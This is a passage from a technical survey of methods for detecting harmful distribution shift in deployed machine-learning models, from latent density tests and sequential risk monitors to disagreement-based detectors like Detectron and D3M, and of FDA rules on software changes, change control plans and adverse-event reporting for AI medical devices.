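For tabular data, *TabMF* (2026) computes one embedding for a whole dataset. Across nine prediction tasks, the distance between the embeddings of the original and shifted data ranked the tasks in almost the same order as their drops in accuracy (rank correlation 0.93). Nine tasks is a small sample, and the ranking doesn't show what distance should trigger a re-evaluation.

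### Two tests for sets of embeddings

*Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations* (Betthauser, Chajewska and colleagues, 2022) compares sets of embeddings without fitting a density. Its perturbation test estimates how much the embeddings can change before they become less useful. The test adds increasing noise to the reference embeddings and measures, at each step, what share of each point's nearest neighbours are still its neighbours. The threshold is the distance between the original embeddings and the noisiest version that keeps this share at or above a chosen level, such as 80%. New data trigger an alarm if their embeddings are farther than this from the originals.

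Their subsample test instead uses the ordinary variation within the reference data. It draws pairs of subsamples from the reference set and measures the distance within each pair. It then does the same for pairs with one subsample from the reference set and one from the new data, and uses a t-test to check whether the two sets of distances differ. Each run used 15 pairs of subsamples with 1,000 embeddings each, and Betthauser and colleagues did 20 runs per comparison.

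The subsample test detected all the large shifts. On images of lymph nodes from a new hospital, where the model's accuracy had fallen from 96.5% to 48.1%, it fired in all 20 runs. But with one distance measure, it also fired in all 20 runs on the ordinary training and test sets of MNIST, where accuracy was 99.4% and 98.4%, a benign shift under a tolerance of five percentage points. With another measure, which compares all points and not only near neighbours, it fired in four of the 20 runs. The perturbation test also fired on these two sets.

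The two tests rarely raised an alarm when there was no shift, but these checks compared a training set with itself. Two separate samples from the same source always differ slightly by chance, and drawing more subsamples makes the t-test more sensitive to that difference without adding any data. The experiments therefore don't show how often the tests would raise an alarm on fresh data from an unchanged source.

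### A latent test for harmful shifts

In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) train the representation so that the test detects dangerous changes and ignores others. They study physical systems such as power grids, whose stability depends on outside conditions such as demand. A system counts as safe if at most a fraction α of the conditions it meets make it unstable. Engineers have records of both the conditions and the system's behavior from a period when it was safe. Later they see only the conditions and have to judge whether the system is still safe.

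An encoder network turns each set of conditions into a latent representation. During training, a second network uses this representation to help reconstruct the system's behaviour, and incurs an extra penalty if it understates instability. Training also spreads the representations from the safe period evenly over the latent space, which gives the test a simple reference distribution.

Let R_0 be the distribution of representations for conditions that lead to stable behaviour, and R_1 the distribution for those that lead to instability. If a share π of new conditions leads to instability, the new representations have the distribution

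Q = (1 − π)R_0 + πR_1.

The test measures how far the new representations lie from a mixture with π = α/2, the middle of the safe range. Zheng and colleagues simulate batches with values of π between 0 and α, then set the threshold so that safe batches exceed it at most 10% of the time, whatever their π. The table compares this test with two simpler ones. One checks for any change in the raw inputs, and the other predicts stability for each input and checks whether the average prediction has changed.

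| System | Measure | Raw inputs | Predicted stability | Latent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a damped spring | False alarm rate | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| | Detection rate | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | False alarm rate | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| | Detection rate | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Power grid (simulated) | False alarm rate | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| | Detection rate | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

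Only the latent test did well on all three systems, but the grid experiment suited it. The equation for Q holds only if stable and unstable cases each keep their old distribution of representations, which is a latent version of label shift, and on the grid only the share of unstable cases changed. A representation trained only to reconstruct behaviour did just as well on the grid.

Zheng and colleagues prove that such a test needs an assumption of this kind. They construct two systems that produce identical data in the safe period, but only one is safe under the new conditions. If R_0 and R_1 drift by no more than a known amount, raising the threshold by that amount still controls the false alarm rate in large samples. But engineers who see no outcomes may not be able to tell how large the drift is.

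### Unfamiliar images with a high density

Density tests assume that unfamiliar inputs have a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can be badly wrong. They trained a normalising flow on the pixels of CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers only 2.389, so an alarm for low density would have missed the house numbers. Two other types of generative model also gave the house numbers a higher density. Similarly, a flow trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing. But a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density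 than house numbers.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute this to flows learning that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. This is true of almost any picture, so a flow can assign a high density without encoding what the picture shows. Their flow, trained only on images of clothing, could predict hidden pixels of a handwritten digit from the pixels around them.

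This objection is weaker against latent density tests, because a classifier's late layers encode more of a picture's content. Kirichenko and colleagues report that flows detect unfamiliar images better when trained on such features. But the AUC of 0.76 for flows on latent representations shows that using these features doesn't solve the problem.

One reply is to test whether an input has a typical density, and to treat an unusually high density as suspicious too. In the 512-dimension example, an input exactly at the mean has the highest possible density. Its squared distance is 0, which is 16 standard deviations below the average of 512, so a normal input would almost never land there. Nearly all normal inputs lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √512 ≈ 22.6 from the mean. The 2019 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues turns this into a test for a batch of M inputs, which raises an alarm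 if

|(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H| > ε,

where H is the average of −log p on the training data and ε comes from held-out data.

With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. It fails when unfamiliar inputs have typical densities. A flow trained on celebrity photographs gave CIFAR-10 pictures almost the same range of densities as the celebrity photographs, so no threshold could separate them. Kirichenko and colleagues also object that real batches usually mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

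Another reply is to divide by a background density. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a generative model on the DNA of known bacteria and tested it on bacteria that scientists discovered later. The density depended heavily on how much of the sequence consisted of the letters G and C, which says little about whether the bacterium is new, and the AUC was only 0.63. They therefore trained a second model on copies of the DNA with random letters replaced, typically 10% to 20% of them. This destroys the distinctive patterns but keeps much of the general composition. The score is

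log p(x) − log p_background(x),

which largely cancels the effect of composition. It clearly outperformed the plain density on both DNA and images. The analyst has to choose how many letters to replace, ideally with the help of some unfamiliar examples.

### How density depends on coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even if the analyst knew the true density. A density is a probability per unit of length or volume, so it changes when somebody stretches the scale. If y is a new coordinate for x, then

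p_Y(y) = p_X(x) · |dx/dy|.

This could matter for the X-ray devices described earlier, some of which record exposure linearly and others logarithmically. Suppose exposure is equally likely to take any value between 1 and 100. On the linear scale, every exposure has the same density. On the logarithmic scale, dx/dy = x, so an exposure of 100 has a hundred times the density of an exposure of 1. A low-density alarm would then flag the weakest exposures, although the patients, the exposures and their probabilities are the same on both scales.

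Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can put the points in almost any order of density without losing information. Forcing the representations to follow a standard Gaussian distribution doesn't help, because another change of coordinates can keep that distribution while swapping the densities of a normal point and an anomaly. Typicality tests have the same weakness.

These proofs use coordinates chosen to mislead the test, and Le Lan and Dinh say people rarely choose such coordinates in practice. The result rules out a general guarantee, but a density test can still work well on a particular representation. A linear change of coordinates doesn't matter, since it multiplies every density by the same number. But ordinary design choices can have a large effect, as Müller and Hein found when they changed only the lengths of the vectors.

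Ratios of two densities avoid the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. The relative Mahalanobis distance is one such ratio, between two Gaussians. But somebody has to choose the background density, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. Records of past failures can replace the guess. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which compares monitors for robots, fits one Gaussian to embeddings from successful runs and another to embeddings from failed runs. The score is high when an embedding is far from the successes and close to the failures. However, a new kind of failure may not resemble the old ones.

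### What the representation leaves out

A classifier need not encode anything that doesn't help with its task. If a network learned to recognise pneumonia without using the edges of the image, two X-rays that differ only at the edges would have the same latent representation. Any density test on that representation would give both X-rays the same score, even if the edges of one showed that it came from an unfamiliar machine.

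Zheng and colleagues point out that an encoder may discard aspects of the input that don't affect stability, so changes in them won't set off false alarms. In one experiment by Ren and colleagues, fine-tuning a pretrained image model on CIFAR-100 raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.67 to 0.94, perhaps because it removed features that had only added noise. The danger is that the encoder may also discard something that was irrelevant in the training data but matters later.

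Distance-preserving feature extractors are a response to this danger. Their designers constrain the network f so that, for any two inputs x and x′,

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖, with a > 0.

The lower bound prevents very different inputs from receiving nearly the same representation. But this helps only if the distance between inputs is meaningful, and distances between pixels often aren't. Moving an X-ray slightly to one side can change thousands of pixels without changing the diagnosis. A network that preserves all differences also preserves harmless ones like this, which may bring back the false alarms that training had removed.

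A latent density test cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the input distribution P(X) unchanged, whichever feature extractor it uses. The representation depends only on the input, so its distribution also stays the same, and the test raises an alarm no more often than its false alarm rate. For example, the test would miss a revision of the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes.

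## The case for acting only on lost performance

Revising a blood-sugar threshold leaves the inputs unchanged, but comparing the model's answers with the new diagnoses reveals the extra mistakes. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore propose monitoring the mistakes. They would issue a warning only when the model's risk in use exceeds its tested risk by more than a set tolerance. They also want users to be able to check for a warning after every case without raising the false alarm rate. Such a monitor works without identifying what kind of shift has occurred.

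### How the test works

With R_S for the risk on the source data, R_T for the risk in use and ε for the tolerance, the test decides between

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε and H₁: R_T > R_S + ε.

If the data keep drifting, the model has no single risk in use, so the test uses the running risk, which is the average expected loss over all cases so far. H₀ is that the running risk never exceeds R_S + ε.

Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the test needs a bound on each. Before deployment, the analyst uses the labelled test data to compute an upper bound U, which lies below R_S with probability at most δ_S. During deployment, the analyst computes a lower bound L_t on the risk in use and updates it with every new label. This bound must be time-uniform, meaning that the probability of it ever exceeding the true risk, at any time t, is at most δ_T. The alarm goes off as soon as

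L_t > U + ε.

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the bounds is wrong, so its probability is at most δ_S + δ_T, however often anyone checks.

Ordinary confidence bounds don't have this property. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard lower bound with a 10% error rate. It kept to that rate when they checked it once, but its error rate soon passed 10% when they recomputed it as data arrived.

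One way to get a time-uniform bound is to use the betting idea from conformal test martingales. For every candidate risk m, an imaginary gambler bets that the true risk is higher. After t cases the gambler's capital is

K_t(m) = (1 + λ_1(ℓ_1 − m)) × … × (1 + λ_t(ℓ_t − m)),

where ℓ_i is the loss on case i (for example, 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer) and λ_i is the stake, which the gambler chooses before seeing the case. If the true risk is m, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the capital has at most a δ_T chance of ever reaching 1/δ_T. The analyst therefore rules out every m whose gambler has got that far, and L_t is the smallest m left. This version assumes that the risk in use stays constant. For drifting data, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound that covers the running risk.

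The loss can be any measure with a fixed upper limit. A hospital could count a missed pneumonia as ten times as bad as a needless follow-up, but a bank couldn't use uncapped financial losses. The alarm can also depend on a relative increase in risk or on a fixed level, such as accuracy below 80%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it altered ones, with an alarm set to tolerate a performance loss of ten percentage points. Of the alterations they tried, only moving the digits within the image consistently set off the alarm, though to a person it looks like the mildest change. They then trained five networks to check this, and all five gave the same result. People may therefore be poor judges of which shifts harm a model.

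### How many labels the test needs

Suppose a model made mistakes on 5% of 10,000 test cases, the tolerance is five percentage points, and δ_S and δ_T are both 2.5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the upper bound on the source risk is

U = 0.05 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.0636.

Adding the tolerance puts the alarm line at about 11.4%.

Suppose the error rate in use is 15%. If the error rate observed in a one-time test on n labelled cases equals the true one, the lower bound is 0.15 − √(ln(1/0.025)/(2n)), which reaches 11.4% at about 1,400 cases.

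A time-uniform bound usually needs more. The time-uniform version of Hoeffding's bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is

L_t = Σλ_iℓ_i / Σλ_i − (ln(1/δ_T) + Σλ_i²/8) / Σλ_i,

where the weights λ_i shrink as cases accumulate. With their weights it takes about 3,700 cases to reach the alarm line. But Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, which is 0.25 for a loss of 0 or 1. With a 15% error rate, the variance is only 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13. A variance-adaptive bound estimates the variance from the data and takes advantage of this, which brings the number back to about 1,400. The table gives approximate numbers for other error rates, with the alarm line still at 11.4%.

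| Error rate in use | One-time Hoeffding bound | Time-uniform Hoeffding bound | Time-uniform, variance-adaptive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 45,000 labels | 250,000 | 70,000 |
| 15% | 1,400 | 3,700 | 1,400 |
| 20% | 250 | 410 | 270 |
| 30% | 50 | 60 | 75 |

The test quickly detects an error rate far above the tolerance, but may take years to confirm one slightly above it. The observed error rate is below the true rate about half the time by chance. The one-time test needs about 2,500 labels to detect a 15% error rate nine times out of ten.

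Later failures are also much harder to prove if the supplier originally tested its model on few cases. With 1,000 test cases instead of 10,000, the alarm line rises to 14.3%, and a one-time test needs about 37,000 labels to detect an error rate of 15%.

A long good record can also delay the alarm, because the running risk averages over the whole period of use. If the model has an error rate of 5% for its first 10,000 cases and 15% from then on, the running risk reaches the alarm line only after another 17,500 cases. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every case and raising the alarm when any of the tests does, but this has a weaker guarantee. The average number of cases before a false alarm is at least 1/δ, where δ is the error probability of each test. With δ = 5%, that guarantees an average of only 20 cases, and a hospital that wants at least 10,000 needs δ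 = 0.01%.

### Adding synthetic labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of true labels the test needs. A second model labels the cases that nobody has checked, and a small sample of true labels corrects its mistakes. At each step they estimate the risk as

R̂ = ηA + B − ηC.

A is the deployed model's average loss on the unchecked cases, measured against the second model's labels. B is its average loss on the checked cases, measured against the true labels. C is its average loss on those same checked cases, measured against the second model's labels. η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model.

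For example, suppose η = 1 and the deployed model disagrees with the second model on 10% of the unchecked cases. On the checked cases, it disagrees with the second model 11% of the time and with the true labels 15% of the time. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by about four points, and the estimate is 10% + 15% − 11% = 14%.

If the checked cases are a random sample, A and C are equal on average and cancel out. The estimate is then correct on average even if the second model is terrible, so the false alarm guarantee requires no assumption about that model's quality. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, and the alarm can go off sooner. The best η is

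η* = Cov(true loss, synthetic loss) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(synthetic loss)),

where n is the number of checked cases and N the number of unchecked ones. If the two losses are unrelated, η* is zero and the estimate uses only the true labels. Zhang and colleagues estimate η* from earlier steps, because choosing it with the current data could bias the result.

In their experiments, each step had one checked case and 15 unchecked ones. On photographs with increasing noise, the true risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at around step 760, and the test using only true labels did so at step 800. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm in the period they studied. For a language model answering questions, the risk crossed the limit at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at around step 500, and the test using only true labels did so at around step 530.

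The synthetic labels shortened the delay by about 20% on the photographs and 12% on the questions. A stronger second model, GPT-4.1, helped more as the labeller, and the alarm for the language model then came at step 450 on average. The default settings in these experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

The method still needs true labels for a representative sample of all cases at every step. A bank that learns only whether its approved borrowers repay does not have such a sample.

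### Predicting errors from the inputs

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use no labels after deployment. They train a second model, an error estimator, to predict the size of the deployed model's error from the input. This can be easier than predicting the outcome. For example, if the deployed model does badly on one group of patients, the estimator only has to recognise that group.

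The estimator's predicted values are often inaccurate, so the method uses labelled source data to choose two cut-offs instead. One defines a high true error, and the other is the value above which the estimator flags a case. The chosen pair is the one that catches the most high-error cases while keeping the share of wrong flags below 20%. After deployment, the method tracks how many cases the estimator flags.

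Suppose 10% of the source cases have high errors. The estimator flags 8% of all source cases, 7% correctly and 1% wrongly. After deployment, it flags 16% of the new cases. If wrong flags still make up at most 1% of all cases, at least 15% of the new cases have high errors. The test compares a lower bound on this 15% with an upper bound on the original 10%, plus the tolerance. A more sensitive version compares it with the 7% of source cases that the estimator flagged correctly.

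The false alarm guarantee depends on that condition about wrong flags. It fails if, for example, a hospital starts to receive many patients who resemble a difficult group but whom the model handles well. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the condition always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

In experiments on four tabular datasets, the estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. The method still detected 83% of the shifts that the same test detected with the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. When the predicted errors were used directly in place of the true ones, the test detected 67% of those shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. On natural shifts between US states and years in census data, the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, with 2% false alarms.

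### Detectron and disagreement between classifiers

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a method for testing whether the training data still determine what the model should answer. Detectron trains new classifiers to match the deployed model's performance on the original data while disagreeing with it as often as possible on the new inputs. This is hard when the new inputs resemble the old ones. If it is easy, the training data don't determine the right answers for the new inputs, and the deployed model's answers may be wrong.

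For a deployed model f, original data P and new inputs Q, each new classifier g minimises a loss proportional to

Σ_P ℓ(g(x), y) + λ Σ_Q ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)).

Here ℓ penalises wrong answers on the original data, and ℓ̃ penalises agreement with f on the new inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues set λ = 1/(|Q| + 1), where |Q| is the number of new inputs. With 50 new inputs, contradicting f on all of them counts for less than one correct answer on the original data.

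Detectron trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with f. The test statistic is the share of new inputs on which at least one classifier disagrees with f. To measure how much disagreement is normal, the analyst repeats the procedure 100 times on held-out samples of the original data. The alarm goes off if disagreement on the new inputs is higher than in 95% of these runs. The test can work with as few as ten new inputs.

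Detectron assumes covariate shift, so outcomes must depend on inputs as they did before. It can also fail if its classifiers are too simple. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, for example, the training data are a central cluster of points labelled 0 and an arc to its right labelled 1, which a straight line separates well. After deployment, the arc becomes a full ring around the cluster, all of it in class 1. Any straight line that separates the original arc from the cluster puts the left side of the ring in class 0, so straight-line classifiers all mislabel those points and can't disagree about them. Podkopaev and Ramdas's own test, which used the true labels, detected this shift after a small number of cases.

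### The three stages of D3M

Each Detectron check needs the original training data and several rounds of training. D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), by Nguyen and colleagues, works in three stages and needs neither after deployment.

In the training stage, the developer builds a classifier whose last layer is Bayesian. For each input, it gives a probability distribution over class scores instead of one fixed set of scores. The deployed model's answer for input i, ȳ_i, is the class with the highest average probability. Individual draws from the distribution may give other answers, each roughly compatible with the training data.

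In the calibration stage, the developer takes m held-out inputs from the original source, without their labels, and draws K alternative sets of answers. For set k, the disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which its answer ŷ_i^(k) differs from the deployed model's:

DisRate(k) = (1/m) Σ 1{ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i}.

The developer records the largest of the K rates, φ = max_k DisRate(k), and repeats this for many held-out samples. This gives a list of the maximum disagreement rates to expect when nothing has changed.

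During deployment, the user collects m new inputs and computes φ in the same way. For a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm goes off if φ is at or above the 95th percentile of the list. Suppose each batch contains 50 inputs and the 95th percentile is 16%. A new batch in which one set of answers differs from the deployed model's on 11 inputs has a rate of 22%, which triggers the alarm. The 5% false alarm rate applies to each batch, not to the whole monitoring period.

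The developer also has to choose a temperature, which controls how much the alternative answers vary. Nguyen and colleagues warn that too high a temperature can make the monitor raise an alarm whether or not anything has changed.

Their theory assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same. If classifiers of this type can also represent the true rule, then whenever the deployed model gets worse on the new inputs, at least one good alternative, the true rule itself, must disagree with it more than before. The proof of the converse, that more disagreement means a worse model, requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + e), where e is a bound on the classifiers' error on the original data and κ is at least the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the most by which the probability of any event can differ between them, so the probability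 of disagreement can't rise by more than κ. The condition therefore can't hold for any real shift, and the proof doesn't rule out alarms about harmless shifts.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe harmful shifts that D3M misses however many inputs it receives. The monitor compares the largest disagreement on the old inputs with the largest on the new ones. If the alternatives already disagree a lot on the old inputs, a new disagreement elsewhere may not raise the maximum, and the detection rate then stays close to the false alarm rate. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because good alternatives cannot contradict it as often.

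### Why no label-free method catches every concept shift

The limit on latent density tests applies to every monitor that uses only inputs and the model's answers. Suppose a recession makes people with the same income, savings and credit history twice as likely to default. If the bank receives the same mix of applicants as before, its model gives the same mix of answers, so an error estimator, Detectron and D3M would receive the same kind of data as before the recession. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed would therefore have only a 5% chance of detecting this shift, even with more of the same data or a better network.

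Ginsberg and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that covariate shift is the only kind anyone can identify without labels. A label shift usually changes the inputs too, and Lipton and colleagues can estimate its size from the model's predictions if they assume that no other kind of shift has occurred. But unlabelled data can't confirm that assumption.

Many concept shifts come with a change in the inputs. A recession may also bring in more applicants who have recently lost their jobs, and a label-free monitor might detect that. But it could not measure how much more often applicants like the earlier ones now default.

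### Separating population changes from data faults

Label-free estimates can also be wrong when the records no longer describe people correctly. Leest and colleagues distinguish a change in the population from a fault in the data pipeline, the software that turns raw records into the model's inputs. Their method, counterfactual model testing, recreates both in older data with known outcomes and measures how well the model performs on that data.

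They show why the distinction matters with the streaming service whose records suggest that customers are listening less. They estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that two methods each worked only for the cause they assumed. Importance weighting, a common method that gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, had an average error of 0.01 when customers really had become less active, but 0.16 when a failed database join had filled half the activity records with zeros. Optimal transport, which assumes that the records have changed while the outcomes have not, had errors of 0.41 for the change in behaviour and 0.05 for the failed join.

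Leest and colleagues first reproduce the data faults in the old data. If customers' ages are now missing from 60% of records, they delete ages from the old data at the same rate and fill the gaps the way the live system does. They then reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only variables that the fault hasn't affected, such as country, and compare the model's predictions on the altered data with the known outcomes.

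Engineers can use the same procedure to decide which fault to repair first. They rerun the test with one fault removed, and the change in the score estimates how much that repair would help. In a simulated twelve-week case, a join that failed for many customers had little effect in week 6, while correcting a changed payment category would have helped most.

In the streaming case with missing data, the combined method's estimates of the model's accuracy were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. But for the F1 score of a loan model with missing data, assuming no change gave a smaller error than the combined method.

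The method relies on engineers recording what the pipeline does, for example whether each join succeeded. Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that the engineers had identified them all. They also assume that the other features and the outcomes are distributed as before among customers with the same values of the unaffected variables. In week 8 of the twelve-week case, the share of customers leaving nearly doubled, and the estimates missed a sharp drop in the model's performance. The service would not have learned of the drop until the true outcomes arrived 37 days later.

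### When the labels come late

The main objection to waiting for evidence of lost performance is that labels arrive late. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test to work when labels arrive in delayed batches and cover only some cases. Its false alarm guarantee holds despite the delay, but the harm from lost performance continues in the meantime.

When an expert can supply the answer, sampling removes much of the wait. A radiologist who reads 50 randomly chosen X-rays a week would need about 28 weeks to produce the 1,400 labels in the example above, but only about five if the error rate had risen to 20%, and one if it had risen to 30%. The sample has to be random, because the error rate on only the strangest images would not describe the model's ordinary work. Synthetic labels can reduce the number of readings a little further. Sampling is much less practical for very rare failures, which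 require far more labels.

When nobody can learn the true outcome early, as with loan repayment, the only evidence available is proxies such as predicted errors or disagreement between classifiers. These can justify caution, such as sending more applications to a loan officer. But a proxy that shows no problem is weak evidence that the model still works.

A hospital can also use a proxy to decide when to pay for labels, but someone then has to be responsible for responding to its alarms. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that the methods of Amoukou and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues and Prinster and colleagues don't include rules for doing so. A hospital could add a rule requiring its radiology department to label 250 randomly chosen recent X-rays within two weeks of a D3M alarm. In the example above, that would give about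 an even chance of confirming an error rate of 20%, but less than an even chance of confirming one of 15%.

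## The case for acting on product changes and reported harm: medical devices

A hospital can set such a rule for its own radiologists, but a regulator has to enforce rules against companies whose data it doesn't hold. If the law required manufacturers to retest a model whenever its inputs had shifted, each manufacturer would choose the reference data, the statistical test, the threshold and the hospitals to sample. It could probably find a combination that detected no shift, and an inspector who suspected this would have to prove that a different combination was the right one.

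Medical device law therefore relies mainly on events that leave a record, such as the release of a new version, a report of an injury or the expiry of a certificate. An inspector can compare the software in a hospital with the version in the manufacturer's files, or the date of a complaint with the date the manufacturer reported it. Companies also know in advance what they have to do. But a model can become much worse without any of these events happening.

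### When a software change needs a new submission

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through the 510(k) procedure for moderate-risk products, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A 510(k) clearance does not expire.

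The manufacturer must file a new 510(k) before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The rule is stricter for high-risk devices, which need full premarket approval. With some exceptions, any change that affects their safety or effectiveness requires a supplement to the approval.

The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes turns the 510(k) rule into a series of questions. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the device to its cleared specification, usually needs no submission. For any other change, the manufacturer asks whether it creates or alters a risk of significant harm that existing safeguards don't control, whether it calls for a new safeguard against such harm, and whether it could significantly affect clinical performance. If the answer to any of these questions is yes,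 the change needs a new 510(k). Otherwise the manufacturer records its reasoning in its own files, which the FDA may see only during an inspection.

This makes the trigger harder to verify than it appears. An inspector can easily establish that a manufacturer retrained its model, but whether the retraining could significantly affect performance is a matter of judgement, and the manufacturer is the first to make that judgement.

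The rule can also discourage manufacturers from fixing their models. If a pneumonia model misses more cases after a hospital buys new scanners, the manufacturer can leave the model alone without filing anything, but retraining it on images from the new scanners will probably require a new 510(k). The Congressional Research Service attributes this problem to a system in which the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same.

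### How a predetermined change control plan works

In December 2022, Congress let manufacturers avoid repeated submissions by authorising predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission, and the FDA authorises them together with the device. The FDA published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

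A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. These may include retraining on new data, accepting images from new makes of scanner, or improving performance for one group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

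The protocol must also name the triggers for retraining and for testing the retrained model. The FDA suggests three for retraining: the new data reach a certain size, the manufacturer observes drift, or a set period has passed. A manufacturer could therefore include one of the statistical tests described earlier in a plan that the FDA authorises. The FDA doesn't prescribe a test or a threshold.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, and promises to keep sensitivity within a fixed margin of its original value. If the retrained model passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. In a second version, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise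 this ability, because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions.

Such a promise can require a lot of data. Suppose the original sensitivity was 90% and the margin is two percentage points. If the retrained model detects 90% of n episodes of instability in the test data, the lower end of an approximate 95% confidence interval is

0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / n).

With 200 episodes the lower end is 85.8%, so the model fails the test even though its measured sensitivity hasn't changed. It reaches 88% only with about 865 episodes, and a careful manufacturer would collect more in case the measured sensitivity comes out slightly low by chance.

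The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the previous version. If a test compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a drop of two points, five updates in a row could lower sensitivity by ten points without failing. When the same test data is reused, developers gradually learn which changes score well on it, so the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

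If a planned change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the manufacturer has to record the failure and abandon the change. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can then seize it or seek an injunction.

### What monitoring a plan requires

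The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they release updates under a plan. It suggests questions for the plan to answer, including how the manufacturer will link adverse events to particular versions, notice a drop in performance for one group of patients, and decide when to return to an earlier version. It also asks whether the manufacturer has a risk-based plan for monitoring performance in real use, but a manufacturer without one can try to justify why it isn't needed.

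A PCCP is also mainly a permission to make changes. The FDA does not treat it as a deviation if a manufacturer does not make a change that the plan allows. If a plan permits retraining when drift passes some threshold, the manufacturer may then retrain the model without a new submission, but the plan alone doesn't guarantee that it will. A hospital that wants retraining to be mandatory at that threshold would have to put the requirement in its contract.

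### Reports of injuries, corrections and recalls

Under Part 803 of the US device regulations, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The limit falls to five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports in writing.

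Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They have the same deadline for reporting serious injuries, which go to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the hospital doesn't know who made the device. They don't have to report malfunctions.

The regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include all claims on the label. On a plain reading, a model with a labelled sensitivity of 90% that now detects only 80% of cases has malfunctioned, even if each missed case looks like an ordinary error. But the manufacturer can discover this only by comparing many results with confirmed diagnoses, and Part 803 doesn't require this comparison.

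Under Part 806, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within ten working days of starting. A correction can be a software update that hospitals install without returning the device. The FDA then decides whether the action is a recall and, if so, places it in one of three classes, with Class I for the most dangerous defects. The agency can order a recall when serious harm or death is reasonably likely, but manufacturers usually act first. If the correction significantly changes the device, the manufacturer may also need a new 510(k).

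### How a model can get worse without setting off a trigger

Suppose a hospital replaces its X-ray machines and the sensitivity of its pneumonia model falls from 90% to 80%. The hospital sees 500 pneumonia patients a year, so the model now misses 100 of them instead of 50.

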